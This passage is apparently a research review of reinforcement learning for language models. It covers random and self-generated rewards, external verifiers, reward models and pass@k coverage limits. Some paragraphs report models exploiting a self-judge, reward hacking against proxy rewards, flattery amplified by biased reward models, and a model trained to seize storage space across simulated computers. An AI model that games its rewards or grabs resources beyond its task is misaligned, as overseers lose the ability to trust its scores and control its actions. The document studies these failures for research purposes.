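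GRPO clips large changes in a token's probability, which may explain the gains from random rewards. Shao and colleagues show that this clipping can amplify a model's common habits even when the reward carries no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code that it cannot run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without, and training on meaningless rewards raised the share with code from 65% to over 90%. If those accuracies had stayed the same, moving from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and using code in every answer would have added 11.5. More frequent use of code would then account for at most about half of the 21.4-point gain.

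Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains from random and wrong rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not on Llama. Gupta and Joshi report from the same paper that, given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama. They also report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training on spurious rewards makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen (2026) disagrees that contamination fully explains the gains and offers a model in which random rewards can also help on uncontaminated problems.

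Results on newly generated problems support Chen on this point. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested OLMo-2 on synthetic arithmetic at different stages of its training. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later versions improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. After the developers began a further stage of training on high-quality, task-focused text, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains.

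Mao and colleagues then trained two versions of the model on the same answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from early in the later stage. On answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. On answers written by the later version, the average gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Both versions received identical data in each comparison, so the difference must come from the model being updated. This is unusually direct evidence that the choice of starting model affects how much the model gains from the same data, as well as which answers it proposes and how it grades them.

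In the best of the 16 runs, the second version improved from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain better shows what random rewards do. Picking the best run requires an answer key, which reintroduces outside information.

Random rewards cannot explain why the majority-vote and true-label updates agree, because random rewards don't push the model in a consistent direction. Random rewards could still explain some of the 13 corrected majority answers. Wilson and colleagues compared that number with chance but not with a random-reward run, and they trained only a Qwen model.

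### Frequent errors and shared errors

A model can start with a wrong majority answer to a problem and still correct it, because its final answer also depends on what it learns from other problems. Whether it does so depends partly on whether its mistakes are scattered or systematic. A model that makes different slips in different calculations may correct many of them, because the sound methods it uses elsewhere reinforce one another and its wrong labels do not. But a model that applies the false rule that doubling the sides of a square doubles its area will make the same mistake on many problems, and voting on them will strengthen that rule. Wilson and colleagues predict that self-labelling will do badly on such misconceptions, but they did not train a model on any.

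The harm from errors that share a direction across prompts depends on the size of the shared error and on whether it points along the true-label update or away from it. A separate reward model's errors were at least as aligned across prompts as the length rule's, but its corrected cosine was still 0.98.

Taking more votes doesn't reveal a systematic error. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate mistakes caused by a small sample from cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, a vote of three samples picks the wrong answer 65% of the time, and a vote of 101 samples about 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong majority cannot generally be identified or corrected without outside supervision.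 The repairs are compatible with this conclusion because they correct some wrong majorities as a by-product of other training, without identifying any of them.

These experiments used problems with checkable answers, so applying their results to values or preferences is an inference. A model that grades its own advice erratically might do little damage, since its errors would tend to cancel over many prompts. One that slightly prefers flattery on every prompt would act more like the length rule, and training on more prompts would not reduce the bias. If so, the share of grades a judge gets right is a poor measure of how safe it is to train on them. A developer would also need to compare the judge's grades with people's on a sample and check whether some property of the answers, such as agreement with the user, predicts where the grades differ.

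## What external rewards add and what still depends on the starting model

Comparing a judge's grades with people's adds information that the model did not supply. An external reward adds such information in every round. How much it helps depends on what the outside source can assess about an answer and on whether the model ever writes an answer that deserves the reward.

### What each outside source supplies

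Checking an attempt against a reference answer supplies very little information, only whether the final answer is right. But that information doesn't depend on the probabilities the model assigns, and reference answers stay just as reliable as the model improves. Their supply is a bigger limitation, because a better model needs harder problems, and He and colleagues point out that trustworthy answers become harder to obtain as models approach expert level. Checking only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, Llama often reached right answers through reasoning that did not support them, and still received the full reward.

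Running a program shows what its code does. He and colleagues describe Absolute Zero, a system that builds its own programming tasks and gets the correct results by running the code, so nobody has to write problems or solutions. They also describe LADDER, which trains a model on integrals. Finding an integral can be very hard, but a program can test a proposed one by evaluating it numerically at a few points. Such checks do not weaken as the model improves, but they miss whatever the tests leave out, such as a security hole in code that returns all the right values.

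In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) used a physical quantity as the reward instead of tests. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote code to free storage space in a network of simulated computers, and they fine-tuned it only on attempts that freed some. In separate test runs, the average space it took over rose from 5.2 gigabytes to 18.1 after one round of training and 25.6 after twelve. They argue that nothing can exploit this reward, because the reward is the resource itself. But the amount of space freed doesn't measure whether freeing it was a good idea, so an outside check can be perfectly accurate and still reward behaviour that nobody would want from an aligned assistant. The researchers designed one part of the task partly to see how long the model would take to unlearn its refusal to write destructive code.

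Proof checkers such as Lean come closest to a complete check, because they verify every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. A proof may take a mathematician years to find and Lean seconds to verify, as He and colleagues note. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Systems like AlphaProof are exposed to this problem because they trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language. A mistranslation may do little harm in training, since the result is still a real problem, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to rely on the result.

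Ordinary text can also supply a reward. He and colleagues describe a group of methods in which the model reasons about a passage and earns a reward for predicting what comes next. One variant, RLP, rewards reasoning according to how much it improves the prediction. For example, if the reasoning raises the probability of the true next word from 20% to 40%, the reward is log 2. He and colleagues argue that this signal grows with the amount of text and not with the model's abilities. That may be too optimistic, since the model has probably already seen much of the same text in pretraining, and the reward then mostly makes it go over that text again more thoughtfully. The reward also doesn't measure whether the text is correct, so a model can earn it by predicting a popular mistake.

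Another method, DuPO, scores an output by how well the model can reconstruct the original input from it. The source would be easiest to reconstruct from a translation that copied it, so this kind of reward needs another check.

A stronger teacher model can supply judgements that the student model could not make. In the experiment by Hiss and colleagues, the teacher's rankings produced about five times the gain of the student's own. The teacher's judgements become less reliable as the student improves, because the student's remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that the teacher might make too.

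Human preferences show which of two answers people would rather have, which no program can compute. With a reward model, as in InstructGPT, a fairly small number of human judgements can shape the whole policy. But the reward model is frozen after training on answers from earlier models, so it may become inaccurate as the policy's answers change. Dodgson and colleagues note that training against a stand-in for human aims is known to produce reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the stand-in but fails at the real aim.

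An error in a reward model can be too rare to show up in testing and still affect most of the trained model's answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a turn of phrase that the reward model overrates by two points, and the answers are otherwise equally good. At β = 0.25, an exact update multiplies the odds of those answers by $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, and their share rises from 0.1% to 75%. Developers can correct this by collecting new human comparisons on the current model's answers and retraining the reward model. They can at least look for a frozen reward model's errors, because those stay the same, while a self-judge's errors can change in every round.

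### A checklist that the model carries out itself

He and colleagues count another method as an external reward, although the model does the checking. They tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 8 and a target of 29, one solution is 3 × 7 + 8. Checking a solution takes one line of arithmetic, even if finding it takes many tries.

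They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. After the model wrote an expression, a second prompt asked it to check that the expression was valid, used each given number exactly once and no others, and equaled the target. The paper describes the model's verdict as the proxy reward used during training, but it also mentions a program that scores the expressions, so it is unclear how the verdict became a reward.

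Both models ended up more accurate than they did with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the judge's verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the judge. The verdicts then recovered and settled at more than 50% agreement with the true reward. The true reward kept rising throughout. He et al. see the recovery as a sign that the model was really learning to solve the puzzles.

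They class the reward as external because the rules of arithmetic decide whether an expression equals 29, whatever the model finds likely. A confidence reward has no such standard. But the model being trained does the checking, so by the stricter definition this is a self-reward with an external rubric. The difference matters for their larger argument that external rewards stay reliable as models improve. A compiler does stay reliable, but the model's checks lost accuracy at step 200, which would not have happened if a program had evaluated the expressions.

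The outcome also depended on the starting model. A version of Qwen3-1.7B that already followed instructions started above 60% accuracy and rose above 80% with either of two checking prompts. The base model learned with only one of them, which told it to analyse the given expression and not look for a new one. This instruction may be why that prompt worked, since *Variation in Verification* found that judges tend to solve a problem again when asked to check an answer. However, the two prompts also differ in other ways.

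### When no sampled answer is right

Suppose a perfect checker grades every answer, so the model's ability to judge answers is no longer a limit. If the model solves some problem with probability 0.001 and each step samples 16 answers, at least one will be right only about 1.6% of the time. In the other 98.4% of cases, every answer scores zero and training has no correct answer to reinforce.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO then learns nothing from the problem, because it scores each answer against the group's average. The table shows how often a group contains at least one right answer.

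| Probability of a right answer | 8 samples | 16 samples | 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.16% | 5% |

Repeated passes through the data help only slowly. In ten passes with 16 samples each, the model has a 15% chance of writing even one right answer to the problem it solves 0.1% of the time. A single right answer has a large effect on training, because GRPO gives a lone success among 16 answers a score of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26.

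This is the same kind of difficulty that the coverage coefficient measures for a model's own favourite answer, but a right answer can be far rarer. The calculation assumes that nothing else changes the right answer's probability. Training on other problems can raise it, so only experiments can show how far an external reward improves a model beyond its starting point.

### More attempts for the starting model

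The best-known experiment of this kind gives the trained model and its starting model the same number of attempts and counts the problems that each solves at least once. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using maths, programming and questions about images, models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

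In one run, they followed Qwen2.5-7B as GRPO trained it on 2,000 competition problems with an answer key.

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| Step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

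Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell by three points on those problems and by five on the test problems. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy on the test problems rose 3.2 points with one attempt but fell 4.4 points with 256, so the later training made the model less useful to anyone who can make many attempts.

When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, three avoided the decline, matching or slightly beating the starting model's pass@256 on the test problems. On MATH-500, all six beat it by 0.2 to 1.2 points. These differences are too small to show that reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve, but they fit poorly with a general claim that it narrows that range.

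On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed on four that the starting model could solve and solved one that the starting model could not. Yue and colleagues also found that the starting model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems. They conclude that training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach and did not create new ones.

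Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning had a different effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its starting model at every number of attempts tested. The teacher supplied the solutions, so the student did not have to find them by sampling.

### Lucky guesses and cut-off answers

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer without knowing how to solve the problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability questions whose answers take only 30 different values. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered all of them correctly within 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among the 30 values would get any given question right within 256 attempts more than 99.9% of the time.

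They propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the model's answers are right. With G(τ) for this share, they prove that

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Pass@k is an average of Cover@τ that gives more weight to low success rates as k grows. At k = 256, half of the weight falls on success rates below 0.27%. On harder versions of the probability questions, the starting model led when τ was below 0.01 but lost most of its coverage by τ = 0.025. The table averages five kinds of problem that differed from the training data. KL-Cov is a training method designed to preserve variety.

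| Model | Pass@1 | Right at least 20% of the time | Right at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. On school maths, they looked at the problems each model solved in under 5% of attempts. The starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that the model could guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, with one unclear case left out for the starting model. The pattern was the same in programming, where solutions rarely pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore explains some results at large k, especially where few answers are possible, but probably not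 the whole pattern.

The two measures also serve different purposes. Cover@τ at high τ is the relevant measure for a user who wants a dependable assistant. Rare successes matter for the coverage limit because further training could reinforce them. Lucky guesses are harmful here, since rewarding them strengthens the bad reasoning behind them.

Chance can also affect the comparison because values of pass@k for neighbouring k come from the same samples, so one unlucky set can push a whole stretch of the curve below zero. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, therefore required evidence of both an early lead and a later deficit, with a margin of error that held over the entire curve. Yang re-ran four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 problems. All four curves crossed, but only one crossing met this standard. It passed narrowly, and failed after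 a correction for the number of models tested. The other three crossings may still be real, because by Yang's calculations 1,000 problems are often too few to detect a deficit of one or two points.

Limits on answer length also matter, because an answer that is cut off counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its starting model on the same problems under different limits. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 31% of the starting model's answers were cut off, compared with 12% of the trained model's, and the trained model stayed ahead. At 32,000 tokens, those shares fell to 6% and 0.4%, and the starting model overtook the trained model after about 15 attempts. Part of the trained model's apparent advantage in reasoning under a tight limit therefore comes from its shorter answers.

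For a cleaner test, Yang sampled 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data, with the 32,000-token limit. ProRL-1.5B came from an unusually long training run.

| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Crossing supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
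| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

The effect that Yue and colleagues described therefore occurs in some models but not all, and it is smaller than it appeared in the early plots. Two models of each size are too few to conclude that larger models don't show it.

### Why some right answers disappear

An exact update with a perfect checker would never lower the probability of a right answer, so the losses must have another cause. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes them to missing evidence. If the model has a 1% success rate on a problem, a group of eight sampled answers will contain no right answer 92% of the time. Such a group reinforces neither the wrong answers nor the right one. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make the shared network concentrate its probability on fewer answers, and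 the probability of the rare right answer may fall to almost zero before the model samples it.

Zhou's remedy first tests the starting model on each training problem. If at least one of eight attempts is correct, training on that problem goes ahead as usual. If none is, the method only penalises the model for drifting from the starting model on that problem. In three repeated runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over ordinary GRPO. The method can preserve solutions the starting model could already find, but Zhou says it cannot discover new ones.

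In Yang's data, the losses are concentrated in very few problems. Of the 1,060 problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL each lost 33 that the starting model had solved within 128 attempts. The reported deficits imply that each also gained about a dozen. Most hard problems got easier. ProRL never solved 44% of the 27 hard problems that the starting model solved exactly once in 128 attempts, but on the rest its typical success rate was seven times as high as the starting model's.

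Training can raise the success rate on one problem and lower it on another, even when the starting model solved both equally often. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and never solved the other. On problems that the starting model sometimes solved but the trained models no longer did, the trained models nearly always finished and gave a clear answer, and more than half of the time they gave the same wrong answer. In about half the cases, that answer was already the starting model's most common mistake.

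ProRL's wrong answers were also hard to correct. Yang took nine of the problems marked as lost in an earlier test of ProRL and gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution by the starting model to continue. With the first 128 tokens, ProRL never reached the right answer. With 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution, it reached the right answer 17% of the time and still failed every attempt on five of the nine problems.

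DeepScaleR was not trained on the test problems, so Zhou's account of empty groups cannot directly explain these losses. They must have come from training on other problems, as did the corrections in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Because the model uses shared parameters for different problems, training on some can evidently improve its performance on one unseen problem and worsen it on another.

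*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) models a policy as a single mixture of solution strategies shared across all problems. Suppose one strategy solves nine of ten problems and another solves only the tenth. A policy that uses each strategy half of the time gets 50% of single attempts right and almost surely solves all ten problems when given 20 attempts at each. If training raises the first strategy's share to 90%, single-attempt accuracy rises to 82%, but the chance of solving the tenth problem within 20 attempts falls to 88%.

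Liu proves that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If the hardest problems depend on strategies that do worse than average overall, the starting model must overtake the trained one in pass@k at some k. The argument needs both conditions. A strategy that works nearly as well as the specialized ones on every problem can replace them without lowering the success rate on any problem, and a policy that chose its strategy separately for each problem would avoid the tradeoff.

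Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" is already built into the assumptions of Liu's theoretical model. The policy starts with a fixed list of strategies, each with a fixed success rate, and training can only change how often the policy uses them. Real training might also improve a strategy or combine two of them. AceReason-7B stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts up to 128, so either one of Liu's conditions doesn't hold in this case or the starting model overtakes it only with more attempts.

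### Longer training, larger groups and worked solutions

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models had not trained for long enough. ProRL, a 2025 training method, extended reinforcement learning to thousands of steps and a wide range of tasks, and its developers argued that this expands what a model can solve. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains levelled off after about 3,000 steps and that maths performance then got worse.

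They blame the group size, which was 16. From the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint, they continued with 512 answers per prompt, and the maths scores started rising again. Their explanation comes from an analysis of a single update to the probabilities of the next token. With Q for the total probability of the right tokens, the change is

$$\Delta Q = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_c-S)(1-Q)A + (S-R_w)\,Q\,B + S\big(Q\,U_- - (1-Q)\,U_+\big)\Big]$$

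Here η is the learning rate, N is the group size, and R_c and R_w are the rewards for right and wrong tokens. S is the sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. A and B are the sums of squared probabilities for the sampled right and wrong tokens, and U₊ and U₋ are the same sums for the right and wrong tokens that the group missed. The first two terms are never negative, so sampled tokens always help. The last term can be negative, and it shrinks as the group grows because fewer tokens go unsampled. A token with 1% probability has an 85% chance of being missed in 16 samples and a 0.6% chance in 512.

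The formula gives each token its own adjustable score, so it leaves out the sharing between problems that seems to cause the losses in Yang's data. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the theory. Under majority voting, by contrast, larger groups of samples made the model collapse sooner, so the benefit of more samples seems to depend on having a reliable way to check answers.

Rising scores alone do not show that a model can solve new kinds of problem. Yang's test included a ProRL model, which, like an ordinary trained model, fell behind its starting model on competition maths when both were allowed many attempts at each problem (large k). ProRL training also included logic puzzles and other tasks, where the starting model may have had more to learn, but Yang's maths results do not cover those tasks.

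Cai and colleagues address the coverage limit directly. They sample 256 attempts at each problem to find the ones the model rarely or never solves. From these they pick ten that it solves only after many attempts and ten just out of reach, and a teacher model writes structured solutions to all twenty. The model learns to imitate these solutions, then trains with GRPO on a mixture with enough solvable problems to provide a learning signal. They repeat the cycle three times, with fresh sampling each time.

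Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, training with the teacher's solutions raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. This is the clearest expansion among these results, but the reward alone did not produce it, because the teacher's solutions gave the models information they had not found by sampling. About 60 worked solutions had a surprisingly large effect, perhaps because they showed the models how to use abilities they already had. Two of the three tests were AIME papers with 30 problems each, so if the tests count equally, solving one more problem on either paper adds more than a point to a model's average.

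Yang's own training runs also suggest that worked solutions add something that a check on the final answer does not. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Yang trained four models with GRPO and one by imitating reference solutions to 1,405 problems, then tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the harder ones. GRPO improved single-attempt results more than imitation did, by about 23 points against 12 in the runs Yang plots. But all four GRPO models fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and ended up solving 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did. The model trained by imitation stayed ahead of the starting model throughout and ended up solving 24 more. These differences are less than one per cent, and only one of the four cases where a GRPO model fell behind met Yang's full standard.

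Developers have begun to combine these methods. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes training a science and maths model first on answer format, then in a long ProRL-style stage, and finally with larger groups, as in BroRL. But the evidence on coverage comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the most careful tests used the smallest of them. A frontier model starts with far better coverage and may get a usable reward from the first step on problems that are out of reach for these models, so these experiments can't show where its limits lie.

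### Alignment goals with and without an outside check

A program can check some of what people want from an aligned model, such as whether a reply keeps to a length limit, uses the language the user asked for or follows a required format. It can also use the log of a simulated office to check whether the model deleted a file it was told to leave alone. These checks stay reliable as the model improves, but each covers only the situations someone thought to build. A model that leaves the file alone in a simulation may have learned to respect instructions, or only to avoid deleting files in that kind of simulation.

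Reference works and source documents can check some parts of factual accuracy, such as a date or a quotation. They help less when every sentence in an answer is true but the choice of facts is misleading.

For advice, fairness and candour, the external reward comes from people or from a reward model trained on their choices. People can judge only what they can see. A patient can tell whether medical advice is clear and kind but perhaps not whether it is correct, and may prefer a flattering reply. Written criteria make judging easier, but someone still has to know which criteria matter. Honesty about the model's own reasons is even harder to judge, because an expert can tell whether an explanation is a good argument for the answer but not whether it describes how the model reached that answer.

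The coverage limit seldom restricts training for goals like candour. The flattering model in the earlier example was still candid in 40% of its answers, so four samples would include at least one candid answer 87% of the time, but training lacks a reward that reliably identifies it. With a hard proof, by contrast, the checker is reliable but the model may not write a valid proof in a thousand attempts. Larger groups and longer training can help with the proof, but if the reward slightly favours flattery, they would only make the model flatter more consistently.
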